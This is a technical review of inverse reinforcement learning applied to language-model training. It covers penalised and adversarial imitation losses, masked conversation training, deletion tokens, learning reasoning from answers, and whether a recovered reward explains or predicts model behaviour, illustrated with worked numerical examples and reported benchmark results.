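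In tests of PaLM 2 at different sampling temperatures, the penalised models did better than the likelihood-trained ones on GSM8K, TL;DR and WMT22, mainly at low temperatures. Likelihood training still covered part of the quality–diversity frontier where accuracy was lower.

In the translation experiments, which tested a wide range of λ, likelihood training scored 32.34 BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) on the test set. The penalised loss scored 34.84 at λ = 0.05 and 34.63 at λ = 0.5, the value with the best development score. The seven penalised settings without on-policy data scored between 33.69 and 35.68, with no steady trend as λ increased. Three runs at λ = 0 used different amounts of on-policy data, which should make no difference at that setting, and scored between 32.31 and 32.77. Having some penalty therefore seems to improve the score by more than the noise,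 but there is little sign that the size of the penalty matters.

The improvement was most visible on small datasets. On small subsets of XSUM, T5-base's performance peaked and then declined with likelihood training, but did not decline with the penalised loss. The entropy bonus could not match this result and lowered task performance. Gains also tended to be larger on datasets with longer responses.

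The extra computation is modest because the soft value comes from logits that the model already produces. The researchers give these times in milliseconds.

| Step | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| Penalised update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling one batch | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

The penalised updates took 4% to 44% longer than likelihood updates. But the IRL batches were larger because they also included samples from the model, so the comparison probably overstates how much time the penalty adds.

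GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a discriminator to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own text and turns the discriminator's output into a reward. It was also competitive with likelihood training on T5, but was hard to stabilise, especially on PaLM 2. The model could avoid negative rewards by ending its response immediately, and when rewards were positive it often wrote until it reached the maximum length.

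The penalised loss may be unstable because fine-tuning treats the pretrained logits as Q-values. Pretraining never fixed the logits' overall level, so the soft values can start far from anything useful. *LS-IQ* (2023) had listed the arbitrary scale of Q and exploding training targets among the weaknesses of *IQ-Learn*. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) reports that naive Q-learning updates on a language model's logits are ineffective. Wulfmeier and colleagues nevertheless found they needed no extra stabilisation. One likely reason is that the likelihood term trains the probabilities directly, whatever the level of the logits.

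### Text that the model writes itself

All these results for the penalised loss come from training on a fixed dataset, except for the WMT22 runs with on-policy data. Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested an online version that applies the penalty to the model's own responses as well as to demonstrations. For T5-base on GSM8K, the online version barely improved accuracy but made the responses much more diverse.

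Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the small gain in accuracy to concatenation, meaning that each new token is added to the end of the text. A model cannot take back a wrong token, so it has less to learn from its own mistakes, a reason Swamy and colleagues also give. Wulfmeier and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze in which the agent's chosen move fails 10% of the time. Online training beat offline training by more than 11% in success rate when the agent could return to the path, but the results were within each other's confidence bounds when it could not. They suggest giving language models a way to recover, such as an action that deletes tokens.

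The maze supports the mechanism but does not show that the mechanism explains the GSM8K result. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) offer a different account, in which the important question is whether the student model can represent the expert's policy. They used reinforcement learning to turn a base model into an expert, then trained the same base model on the expert's answers. SFT matched the expert on a number puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems. On-policy distillation, in which the expert scores the student's own responses, improved neither accuracy nor training speed.

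SFT fell well short when the expert was a much stronger model from another family, or when the demonstrations were ground-truth solutions. Zhang and colleagues prove that online training can help in such cases even if each response is a single action and errors cannot accumulate.

The small T5 models probably could not represent the source of their demonstrations either, so on this account we might expect online training to help. But the two online methods receive different information. In distillation, the expert supplies its probability for each response the student writes. The online version of the penalised loss has no expert, and uses the model's responses only as text on which to penalise the reward. This difference could explain the small gain in accuracy without invoking unrecoverable mistakes.

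### What the learned reward tracks

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested whether the implicit reward contained useful information. They summed it over responses that the models generated for the validation sets, then computed the rank correlation between these sums and the task scores.

| Task and score | Penalised loss | Likelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TL;DR, ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
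| WMT22, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K, accuracy with calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| GSM8K, accuracy without calculator | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The higher figures come from the online version, in which 10% of the training data is sampled from the model. The researchers found this on-policy data important for consistent correlations across tasks. The formula for the optimal reward suggests why. If the model generates a token that never occurs in that context in the demonstrations, ρ_E is zero, so the formula has no finite value and the offline loss never evaluates the reward there. When 10% of the model's own samples are mixed into both distributions, the ratio becomes 10 and the reward is 2(1 − 10) = −18. Training on these samples therefore makes the reward separate the model's text from the demonstrations, much as GAIL's discriminator does.

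The near-zero correlations for likelihood training are less informative than they look. Without discounting, a response's total reward is V(x) + log π(y | x), and likelihood training does not constrain V(x). Arbitrary differences in V(x) between prompts could therefore hide any signal in the log-probability. Ranking responses to the same prompt would remove this problem because they share the same V(x).

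The correlation also depends on the metric. ROUGE and BLEU measure overlap with a reference text, so a reward that is higher for text resembling the demonstrations should correlate with them. The correlation with GSM8K accuracy was only 0.17. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that accuracy depends only on the final number, so most of each response does not affect the score.

### Recovering a reward or smoothing a policy

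Wulfmeier and colleagues hypothesise that IRL does better because it uses information from whole sequences. Its better diversity and resistance to overfitting could also come from smoothing, which is the effect of the entropy bonus in the one-token example. The reward at the solution in that example contains no information beyond the data and the strength of the smoothing.

Two results count against the simplest version of this explanation. The entropy-regularised baseline did worse, and λ = 0.05 gave most of the gain on WMT22, although it lowers the probability in the one-token example only from 0.80 to 0.78. Neither result is decisive. The baseline spreads probability over unsuitable tokens, which the χ² penalty avoids, so it is a poor test of smoothing in general. A better control would penalise the variance of log π at each token but leave out the value of the next state. If that worked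 as well as the full loss, the sequential part of the loss would be unnecessary.

Another test is to train a policy on a learned reward and see whether the policy improves. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) does this with a different method, PARED, and cites the 2024 work as a precedent. The discriminator's only inputs are eight features of a response, including its length, its topics, and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from a separate language model. The reward is the log of the discriminator's probability that the response is a demonstration.

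Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and children, and a judge model compared the trained models with the original. The SFT model won 79.0% of non-tied comparisons. Reinforcement learning on the PARED reward raised this to 85.8% when it started from the SFT model, but reached only 72.1% when it started from the original model. Training the SFT model to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings lowered its win rate to 73.8%, so the weighting learned from the demonstrations mattered.

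These results show that a reward learned from demonstrations can improve a model after SFT. They do not show that the implicit reward of Wulfmeier and colleagues would do the same, because PARED restricts the reward to a few features and uses another model's ratings. PARED's results are also a reason for caution about rewards that separate demonstrations from model text. Given a held-out demonstration and a held-out model response, its discriminators ranked the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when the same reward was used to choose the best of 16 responses from one model, the chosen response beat a random alternative in only 58% of comparisons, excluding ties.

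## When the data omit actions or the next state is uncertain

So far, we have assumed that the model writes every token after the prompt and that the data contain every token it should write. The first assumption fails for chat assistants and agents, because users and tools write part of the transcript. The second fails for reasoning models if the demonstrations contain answers but not the steps that led to them. A related problem arises when a model can delete its own tokens, because finished text doesn't show the deletions.

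### Replies that the model does not write

In a conversation, the state can still be the full transcript. The model appends tokens until it ends its turn. The user or a tool then appends a reply that the model cannot predict with certainty, so the transition at the end of each turn is random.

Causal IRL still reduces to the likelihood of the model's own actions, as it does under any random transitions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) defines the objective as the likelihood of the observed actions given the states in which the agent took them. For a conversation with an unrestricted reward, this is the teacher-forced likelihood summed over the model's own tokens, with user and tool replies as context. Developers get the same sum when they mask the loss by multiplying it by zero on user and tool tokens.

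Suppose the model gives its own three tokens in a transcript probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the user's reply has probability 0.01. The masked log-likelihood is log 0.36 = −1.022. Including the reply would subtract another 4.605 for every policy, so it cannot affect which policy is best.

Training on the user's replies too would treat them as actions, as if one author had written both sides of the conversation. If the model were a table with separate logits for each prefix, this would not change the probabilities of the model's own tokens. In a real network, the two sides share weights, so training the model to predict users can change how it answers them.

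The trajectory-level model cannot ignore the replies, because it scores whole transcripts. Suppose an assistant can answer from memory or call a search tool that finds a relevant page 25% of the time. In 100 demonstrations, it answers from memory 60 times and searches 40 times, and by luck 16 of the 40 searches succeed. The causal model needs only the 40% search rate. The trajectory-level model multiplies exp(R) by the probability of the search result, so to match the data exp(R) must be proportional to these ratios:

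| Transcript | Share of the data | Probability of the result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Successful search | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Failed search | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

A successful search gets log 2 more reward than a failed one, although the assistant had no influence over the result. If 10 searches had succeeded, as expected, both ratios would be 0.40. Six lucky results therefore appear in the fitted reward as a preference. When the model is used to predict choices from known rewards, it has the opposite error and overvalues gambles, as in the earlier risky-choice example.

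The assumption of deterministic transitions fails in conversations, so the likelihood of the model's own tokens replaces the likelihood of the whole text.

### Recovering a reward when replies are random

Masked training produces a policy, but an analyst who also wants a reward still has work to do. Van der Laan and colleagues start from the reward log π, which is always a solution, and obtain the others by potential shaping:

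r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

To select one solution, they require the rewards in each state to average zero under a chosen reference distribution μ over actions. Substituting the formula into this condition gives

V(s) = Σₐ μ(a | s) ( γE[V(s′)] − log π(a | s) )

Once the policy is known, this equation is linear in V. The algorithm first trains a classifier to predict actions from states, which is behaviour cloning again. It then runs rounds of regression, each using the previous round's estimate of V to predict the right-hand side of the equation at the next state from the current state and action. Each round multiplies the remaining error by γ, so the number of rounds needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of observations.

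In the search example, let answering from memory be the reference action, with reward 0, and let it end the episode. V is then −log of the probability of answering from memory. This is −log 0.6 = 0.511 before a search. Suppose the assistant falls back on memory 20% of the time after a good page and 80% of the time after a bad one, so V is 1.609 or 0.223. With no discounting, the average after a search is 0.25 × 1.609 + 0.75 × 0.223 = 0.570, and the reward for searching is

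log 0.4 + 0.511 − 0.570 = −0.975

Searching therefore has a negative reward, which the assistant sometimes accepts for the chance of a good page. Each transcript contains only one search result, so the analyst has to use multiple transcripts to estimate the true average, 0.570. From the lucky sample above, the analyst would estimate 0.778 and infer a reward of −1.183.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains why we cannot find V by minimising the squared error in the soft Bellman equation one transcript at a time. One observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of the soft Bellman value, but squaring the error adds the variance of V(s′). Here that variance is 0.36, so even the correct solution has a positive loss, and a learner can lower the loss by giving good and bad pages more similar values. The regression avoids this problem because it holds its targets fixed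 within each round, which makes the variance a constant that the fit cannot reduce.

In conversations, the same issue would affect the penalised loss of Wulfmeier and colleagues, which takes the expectation over the next state before squaring. Within a turn, the next state is certain, so the calculation is exact. At the end of a turn, using the single observed reply in place of the expectation would bias the penalty.

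If the model writes the whole response, the regressions become a direct calculation. Let the reference action be the end-of-sequence token, so that stopping always has reward 0. The soft value of a prefix is then −log of the probability of stopping there. For any other token, with no discounting, the reward is

r(s, a) = log ( π(a | s) π(end | s followed by a) / π(end | s) )

Suppose a model stops immediately with probability 0.1 and writes "yes" with probability 0.6, then stops with probability 0.5. The reward for "yes" is log(0.6 × 0.5 / 0.1) = log 3, because "yes" is three times as probable as an empty response. The model computes all these probabilities when it processes the text. A uniform reference distribution would also give an exact answer, but V would then depend on every possible continuation.

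Some uses of a reward don't depend on which solution is chosen. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that all the solutions give the same difference in value between two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, so log π is enough for that comparison. Log π would not be enough to predict how the assistant should behave if the search tool became twice as reliable, because that would change the dynamics.

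The guarantees weaken as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The error bound multiplies the classifier's error by 1/(1 − γ), which is about 33 at the value of 0.97 used in the experiments. The experiments used three small gridworlds and gave every method the true transition probabilities, so they did not test whether regression works when the dynamics are unknown. The paper's text and table both give the new method less than a tenth of the baseline's reward error on an 8 × 8 grid with linear rewards, but they conflict on which method's estimates correlate better with the truth when rewards are non-linear.

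### A token that deletes

Wulfmeier and colleagues suggested that online IRL might help more if language models could delete tokens. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) had already added a backspace action that removes the last token. The next state is still certain, but the states no longer form a tree, because the text "a" can result from writing "a", or from writing "b", deleting it and writing "a". The same prefix can also recur without limit, so Cundy and Ermon use a discount factor below 1, which ordinary text generation does not need.

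Finished text does not reveal how many deletions came before it. Suppose the data contain only "a", while the model writes "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2. If it deletes "b" half the time and tries again, the final text is "a" with probability

0.8 + 0.08 + 0.008 + … = 0.889

Teacher forcing on the visible text scores only the direct route, which has probability 0.8 regardless of how the model handles "b". Likelihood training therefore does not reward the model for deleting the mistake. It also lowers the probability of a backspace in every state that appears in the data, because no demonstration uses one there.

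Cundy and Ermon replace the likelihood with a divergence between the visit frequencies of the model and the data. They adapt the *IQ-Learn* objective to compare the data with an equal mixture of the data and the model's own text, so training also covers the states that follow mistakes. The method is for models that still make errors, since a model that matched the data's visits perfectly would never write "b" or need the backspace. Without a backspace, the loss approaches ordinary likelihood with discounted token weights as the entropy bonus shrinks to zero.

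The model still needs examples of deletion. With a small probability, Cundy and Ermon insert a random token into a training text and follow it with a backspace. They record the correct next token as the action at that position, as if the environment had replaced it with the random one, so the model isn't trained to write the random token. This makes the transitions random during training, although they are deterministic when the model generates text. Cundy and Ermon acknowledge that this mismatch introduces bias, but found that training with these examples worked better than training without any examples of deletion.

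The extra action adds little computation to each pass through the network. During training, an attention mask hides deleted tokens, so the network can still process a whole sequence at once. After a deletion during generation, the model reuses the stored computations for the shorter text. The loss also requires samples from the model, which Cundy and Ermon store and reuse because that part of the objective can be computed on text from any policy.

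They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 arithmetic questions in various number bases and tested it on 200 others. SequenceMatch was more accurate than likelihood training, with or without examples of the backspace. The improvement was small when the training data contained no inserted mistakes. Inserting plausible but wrong digits also helped likelihood training with a backspace, but inserting random tokens from the whole vocabulary helped only SequenceMatch. In four examples that began with wrong digits, the SequenceMatch model always deleted them and reached the correct answer in three.

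In the second experiment, the models continued web text. MAUVE measures how closely the distribution of generated text resembles that of human text. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for repetition.

| Training | MAUVE (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.85 | 6.99 |
| Likelihood with backspace | 0.84 | 7.02 |
| Likelihood with unlikelihood penalty | 0.89 | 7.10 |
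| SequenceMatch | 0.91 | 7.13 |

Adding a backspace to likelihood training made no clear difference, so the change of objective seems necessary for SequenceMatch's gain. Its lead over unlikelihood training is within the reported error bars of 0.02. SequenceMatch has the worst perplexity, as expected, because perplexity measures the token likelihood that the other methods optimise more directly.

### Reasoning that the data leave out

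A reasoning model writes a series of steps z before its answer y, but many datasets contain only questions and answers. Some of the demonstrator's actions are then missing. The probability of an answer to question x is a sum over all the reasoning that could have come before it:

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) π(y | x, z)

When the data contain an answer but not the reasoning before it, the answer's probability is a sum over all possible reasoning sequences, called the marginal likelihood. Teacher forcing cannot compute it, because each answer token depends on the missing reasoning tokens. The logarithm of the sum also doesn't split into one term per token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and sequences of 2,048 reasoning tokens, the sum has about 10⁹⁶²³ terms.

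Suppose only two lines of reasoning are possible. The first, which the model produces 90% of the time, leads to the demonstrated answer with probability 0.1. The second, which it produces 10% of the time, leads there with probability 0.8. The marginal likelihood of the answer is 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17. Given the answer, the second line of reasoning has probability 0.08/0.17 ≈ 0.47, and the first has probability 0.53. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the average of the ordinary teacher-forced gradients for the two lines, weighted by these probabilities. Training makes the second line more common because its weight, 0.47, is greater than its current probability, 0.1. Such reasoning is hard to find when it is rare among an enormous number of alternatives.

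Missing steps also weaken what the data can establish about a reward. If R scores the reasoning and answer together, the log-likelihood of an answer is

log Σ_z exp R(x, z, y) − V(x)

When the data include answers but omit the reasoning, they constrain only the total probability of all the reasoning that leads to each answer. Moving probability from a sound argument to a nonsensical one with the same answer doesn't change the likelihood. The negative log-likelihood is also a difference between two convex functions, so it can have local minima even when the reward is unrestricted.

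Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) met this problem in *From Language to Programs* when training a model to turn instructions into programs. Their data gave the result of each correct program but not the program itself. They found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that produced the right result, almost all of them for the wrong reason. If one of these wrong programs starts out 100 times as probable as the correct one, it receives about 99% of the gradient. To counter this, they added randomness to the search for programs and spread the updates more evenly among the programs that gave the right result.

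They also showed that if the reward is 1 for producing the demonstrated result and 0 otherwise, the expected reward on an example equals its marginal likelihood. Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of these probabilities over the examples, while maximum likelihood maximises their product. Raising one example's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much to the sum as raising another's from 0.50 to 0.51, but it increases the log-likelihood 35 times as much.

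### Learning to reason from answers

Exact matching works for a numerical answer but not for a poem, because the chance of reproducing the demonstration is negligible. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses IRL to learn a reward r(x, y) that depends only on the question and answer. As in the method of Li and colleagues, a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, and each update raises the reward of expert answers and lowers that of the policy's own answers.

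The sum over reasoning drops out of the calculation. The policy writes reasoning before its answer, but the reward depends only on the answer. If the penalty also covers the reasoning, the exact solution changes how often each answer occurs but keeps the reference model's distribution of reasoning given that answer. Longer or more careful reasoning therefore becomes more common only if it leads to answers with higher rewards.

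This saving requires rollouts, which teacher forcing avoids. The exact likelihood gradient also requires samples from the best policy for the current reward. Cai and colleagues approximate these with samples from the policy they are training.

In the simplest version, a critic reads one answer and decides whether it came from the expert or the policy. The reward is the critic's probability of choosing "expert". As the policy improves, the critic ends up guessing and the reward becomes noisy. The final method, RARO, therefore shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question. The critic can pick one as the expert's or declare a tie, which gives both the critic and the policy a partial reward. One language model serves as both critic and policy. Half of the critic's training examples use earlier policy answers, because otherwise the policy could cycle back to kinds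 of answers that the critic no longer detects.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks, with a limit of 2,048 reasoning tokens. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general math problems. In the poetry task, GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the expert's.

| Method | Countdown accuracy, 1.5B | DeepMath accuracy, 7B | Poetry win rate, 7B |
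|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT on answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT with added rationales | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Reward from answer likelihood | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | not applicable |

The way several of the baselines handle the missing reasoning explains their limits. SFT on answers leaves it out, so it maximises the likelihood of a model that answers immediately. SFT with rationales uses the original model to generate reasoning for each expert answer, then treats that reasoning as if the expert had written it. One version of the answer-likelihood method rewards reasoning by log π(y | x, z). The average of this reward is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. In the example with two lines of reasoning, the average is −2.09 and the log marginal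 likelihood is log 0.17 = −1.77.

On Countdown, a model trained with RARO learned to propose combinations, check them and abandon those that failed, so it could recover from a mistake without deleting any tokens. Its accuracy rose to 61.3% when the researchers allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens at test time, whereas the SFT model stayed at 40.7% regardless of the limit.

The tests support the method more strongly than they support its derivation. The likelihood argument covers a critic that scores one answer at a time, but RARO's critic compares two. When Cai and colleagues removed the comparison, the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 36.9%, which is close to SFT's 35.7% and slightly below the answer-likelihood method's 37.7%. Removing the stored answers lowered accuracy to 35.4%. Much of RARO's advantage therefore depends on changes that made training more stable, which the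 equivalence with maximum likelihood does not explain.

In mathematics, the comparison may also work partly as a verifier. A critic that sees the expert's answer can learn to reject policy answers that differ from it and declare a tie when they agree. The critic can't check poems this way, so the improvement in poetry is better evidence that it learned something more general. However, that evidence comes from one judge model, and the policy and critic rewards oscillated during training.

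After training, the critic was also used to choose among 16 answers in a knockout tournament, which raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath to 53.6%. But Cai and colleagues warn that the critic's choices can differ greatly at different points in training, and that they could not easily extract a stable set of criteria from its explanations. The accuracy gain therefore does not show that the critic is a fixed reward that explains the expert's behaviour.

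## The objection that the recovered reward explains nothing

Next-token training recovers a reward only in the sense that the trained model is soft-optimal for some reward. The same is true of a network with random weights and of a model trained on noise. If every model is soft-optimal for some reward, then calling a model soft-optimal seems to add nothing to a description of its text.

### A reward for every policy

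If the reward for each token is its log-probability under the model, r = log π, then every soft value is log 1 = 0, as in the four-string example. Q therefore equals log π, and the soft-optimal policy is π.

The same result holds outside text. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version for finite decision processes with a discount factor below 1, including those with random transitions and recurring states. For any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal at temperature 1 with v as its soft value. That reward is log π plus a potential-shaping term computed from v, and the term is zero when v = 0. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, a reward has 40 numbers and a policy has 30 free ones, so the analyst can choose the remaining 10,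 one for each state. The theorem requires positive probabilities because an action with probability zero would need an infinitely negative reward. Language models meet this condition because a softmax over finite logits never gives a token probability zero.

This construction attributes to a model the odd goal of imitating itself. Under the reward log π, the expected reward plus entropy of any policy π′ is −KL(π′ ‖ π), which is highest when π′ = π. A network that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 gets a reward of −10.82 for each token and an entropy bonus of 10.82 at each step. We could describe it as an agent that dislikes writing exactly as much as it enjoys variety, and no sample of its text could count against this description.

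Ordinary utility functions have the same difficulty. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call it trivial that every policy maximises some idiosyncratic utility function that "overfits" its behaviour. For example, a falling stone perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever the stone does and 0 to everything else.

### What the objection leaves standing

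Rafailov and colleagues present the same fact as a useful property, writing that a language model is "always the optimal soft Q-functions for some reward function". *Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) restates this as a proposition that a language model "can be seen as an optimal soft Q-function under some reward".

In both papers, the useful part is the formula that connects rewards to probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues want to fine-tune a model so that its reward agrees with human preferences. At temperature β, the formula gives a response the total reward

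β log ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + V(x)

where π_ref is a reference model. V(x) cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so in direct preference optimisation the model's probabilities predict how often people will prefer each one.

The prediction can be wrong, because people's choices are a separate source of data. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model is uniform. A model that gives response A probability 0.8 and response B probability 0.2 predicts that people prefer A 80% of the time, but a survey might find 50%. Some patterns of choice do not fit any reward. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time, every comparison requires a reward difference of log 4, but the three differences must sum to zero.

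*Direct Value Optimization* applies the formula using information about correct answers. Its actions are whole reasoning steps, and a tree search estimates the value of each partial solution from the final answers it leads to. Training then matches the log-ratio of a step's probabilities under the model and the reference model to the change in value the step produces. With β = 1 and no reward for the step itself, a step that raises the estimated value from 0.5 to 0.75 should become e^0.25 ≈ 1.28 times as probable as under the reference model.

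Three rounds of this training raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct from 74.6% to 80.6% on grade-school mathematics and from 22.5% to 26.5% on the harder MATH problems. The proposition was equally true of the model before and after training, so the improvement is evidence for the value estimates, not the proposition.

The objection also leaves the equality of the two training objectives intact. The existence claim concerns one model at a time, whereas the equality compares models. In the four-string example, with frequencies of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 for aa, ab, ba and bb, the uniform model is soft-optimal for its own reward. But that reward gives the data a mean log-likelihood of −1.386, against −1.221 for the best reward. Under the equality, ranking rewards by this mean log-likelihood is the same as ranking models by teacher-forced likelihood. The equality is not empty, because it fails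 when the reward carries a squared penalty. But it is a theorem about training procedures, and it doesn't explain why people wrote the text or how a network predicts it.

### Whether next-token models look ahead

Blondel and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the equivalence. They write that an autoregressive model "inherently has the ability to look ahead" if it can learn the right logits.

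Part of this follows from the chain rule of probability. The probability of starting with "a" is the total probability of the strings that start with "a", which is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 in the data. A model that picks letters at random also satisfies the rule, with 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Therefore, the agreement between a model's next-token probabilities and its own continuations is not evidence of planning.

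The soft values can't answer the question either, because they depend on which reward the analyst chooses. One reward that fits the four strings is zero for the first letter, so the preference for "a" comes entirely from the soft values of the next states, which are log 6 after "a" and log 4 after "b". Under the reward log π, all soft values are zero and the preference comes entirely from the immediate reward, so an agent that ignored the future would choose each letter with the same probabilities as one that planned.

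Cao and colleagues make the stronger claim that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator. This is too strong for text, where the trajectory formula fits far-sighted agents just as well, although we can always interpret the demonstrator as short-sighted.

A model can also reproduce the results of planning without planning. If an author chooses the first letter with the second in mind, the frequency of first letters reflects that choice. A table that stores the frequency 0.6 therefore gives the right probability for the first letter without evaluating any continuation.

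To find evidence that a trained network looks ahead, researchers would have to test it on new problems in which the first token depends on what can follow. If a network gave "yes" a probability near 0.8 for x in the earlier three-variable logic puzzle, and was similarly accurate on many unfamiliar puzzles, it would have to be computing something about the possible endings. To show that it represents a particular ending before writing the first token, researchers would also need to alter that representation and check whether the tokens leading up to that ending change.

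The experiments by Blondel and colleagues do not test this, because their synthetic strings contained no rule that a network could apply to new cases.

Blondel and colleagues direct their reply about planning at Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), who argue that next-token training is structurally myopic. Their reply applies only to the minimum of the training objective, so Bachmann and Nagarajan could still be right about the networks that training produces. Blondel and colleagues also cite work that traces planning failures to spurious correlations. Whether training overcomes these problems is an empirical question, and their proviso about learning the right logits does not settle it.

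### A limited reward can fail

One reply to the objection is to restrict the reward before looking at the data. The earlier reward that depends only on whether a string is aa gives a mean log-likelihood 0.022 lower than the best unrestricted reward does. Over 1,000 strings with the same frequencies, the data are about three billion times less probable under the restricted reward, so we can reject the proposal that the writer cares only about aa.

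The one-parameter reward would have explained something if it had fit the data, because a single number would have predicted three independent frequencies. An unrestricted reward needs three numbers to fit those frequencies, so it is no simpler than the frequencies themselves.

This reply works for IRL in general but does not help much with next-token training. A real network limits the reward to what its logits can express, but nobody can usefully describe which rewards that excludes. An explicit limit makes the hypothesis testable, but IRL then usually no longer reduces to ordinary training.

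### Banning a string

We might also expect a genuine reward to predict what happens when the available options change. Suppose a new rule forbids the string "ab". A soft-optimal agent keeps its rewards and recomputes its soft values. Only one continuation remains after "a", so V(a) falls from log 6 to log 5, while V(b) stays at log 4. The agent now starts with "a" with probability 5/9 and always follows it with another "a".

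A language model with the forbidden token masked behaves differently. Masking sets the probability of "b" after "a" to zero and rescales the other probabilities in that state. The model still starts with "a" 60% of the time, and all of that probability now goes to "aa".

| String | Before the ban | Soft-optimal agent | Masked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.6 |
| ab | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
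| ba | 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| bb | 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |

The gap is larger when the forbidden string is more common. If the frequencies of aa and ab were swapped, the agent would write aa with probability 0.2 after the ban, while the masked model would still write it with probability 0.6.

The agent's figure of 0.556 is the same for all the equivalent rewards. Potential shaping changes the total reward of every string by the same amount, so log π also gives 0.556. We can derive a testable prediction even from this seemingly empty reward if we assume that the agent will keep its reward and replan.

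The same prediction follows without a reward. The probability 0.556 is 0.5/0.9, the original probability of aa given that the string is not ab. Sampling from the original model and discarding every ab gives the same frequencies. The ban therefore tests whether a system adjusts its early choices to later restrictions, and reveals little about what it values.

The test also requires us to hold the reward fixed. The masked model is soft-optimal for a different reward, the logarithm of its new probabilities, so if we could change the reward after the ban, we could always explain the result.

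Testing a real network is harder than this example suggests. Masking happens outside the network, which receives no information about the ban, so the result will be 0.6 whether or not the network can plan. An experimenter could instead state the ban in the prompt, but the prompt is part of the state, and an unrestricted reward can score responses to a new prompt in any way. Predicting 0.556 therefore also requires assuming that the instruction doesn't change the rewards of the other strings.

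With 1,000 samples, the standard error would be about 0.016, small enough to distinguish 0.556 from 0.6. But a result near 0.556 would be ambiguous if the network had trained on similar instructions, because it could have learned the adjusted frequencies directly.

### Changing what an action leads to

Some rewards that agree under every ban predict different behavior when the consequences of an action change. Suppose the string is limited to one letter. Under the reward given at the end of a two-letter string, both first letters are worth 0, so the agent chooses each half the time. Under log π, they are worth −0.511 and −0.916, so the agent still chooses "a" 60% of the time. The two rewards also predict different behavior with a discount factor of 0.5, because it halves the soft values that determine the first letter under the first reward.

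| Condition | Probability of starting with "a", reward paid at the end | Probability of starting with "a", reward log π |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-letter strings | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ab forbidden | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| One letter only | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Suppose two agents share a reward but have different discount factors or transition rules. Each agent's policy gives the reward in terms of that agent's unknown soft values. Subtracting one expression from the other removes the reward and leaves linear equations in the soft values. If the two environments differ enough, these equations either determine the reward up to a constant or have no solution. If there is no solution, the agents cannot share a reward, so the hypothesis of a shared reward can be refuted. *Identifiability and generalizability from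 multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and finds a degree of freedom that observing policies cannot remove.

Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique in economics, the argument that a pattern fitted to people's behaviour under one policy may no longer hold when the policy changes. To predict behaviour under the new policy, an economist needs to know what people value.

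Plain text has only one transition rule and no variation in the discount factor. A single environment can sometimes be enough to identify the reward if the reward does not depend on time and the agent faces a deadline. The agent's choices in the same state then change as the deadline approaches, which helps separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues show that this works in a deterministic process if, for example, the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within d steps. Observing the agent's policy over d + 1 steps is then enough if the analyst knows the final reward.

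Text does not meet their conditions because no prefix recurs. Each prefix has a fixed length, so an analyst never sees the same choice at two different distances from a fixed deadline. Generation also never returns to the prompt, so adding the same amount to the reward of every possible first token changes no decision.

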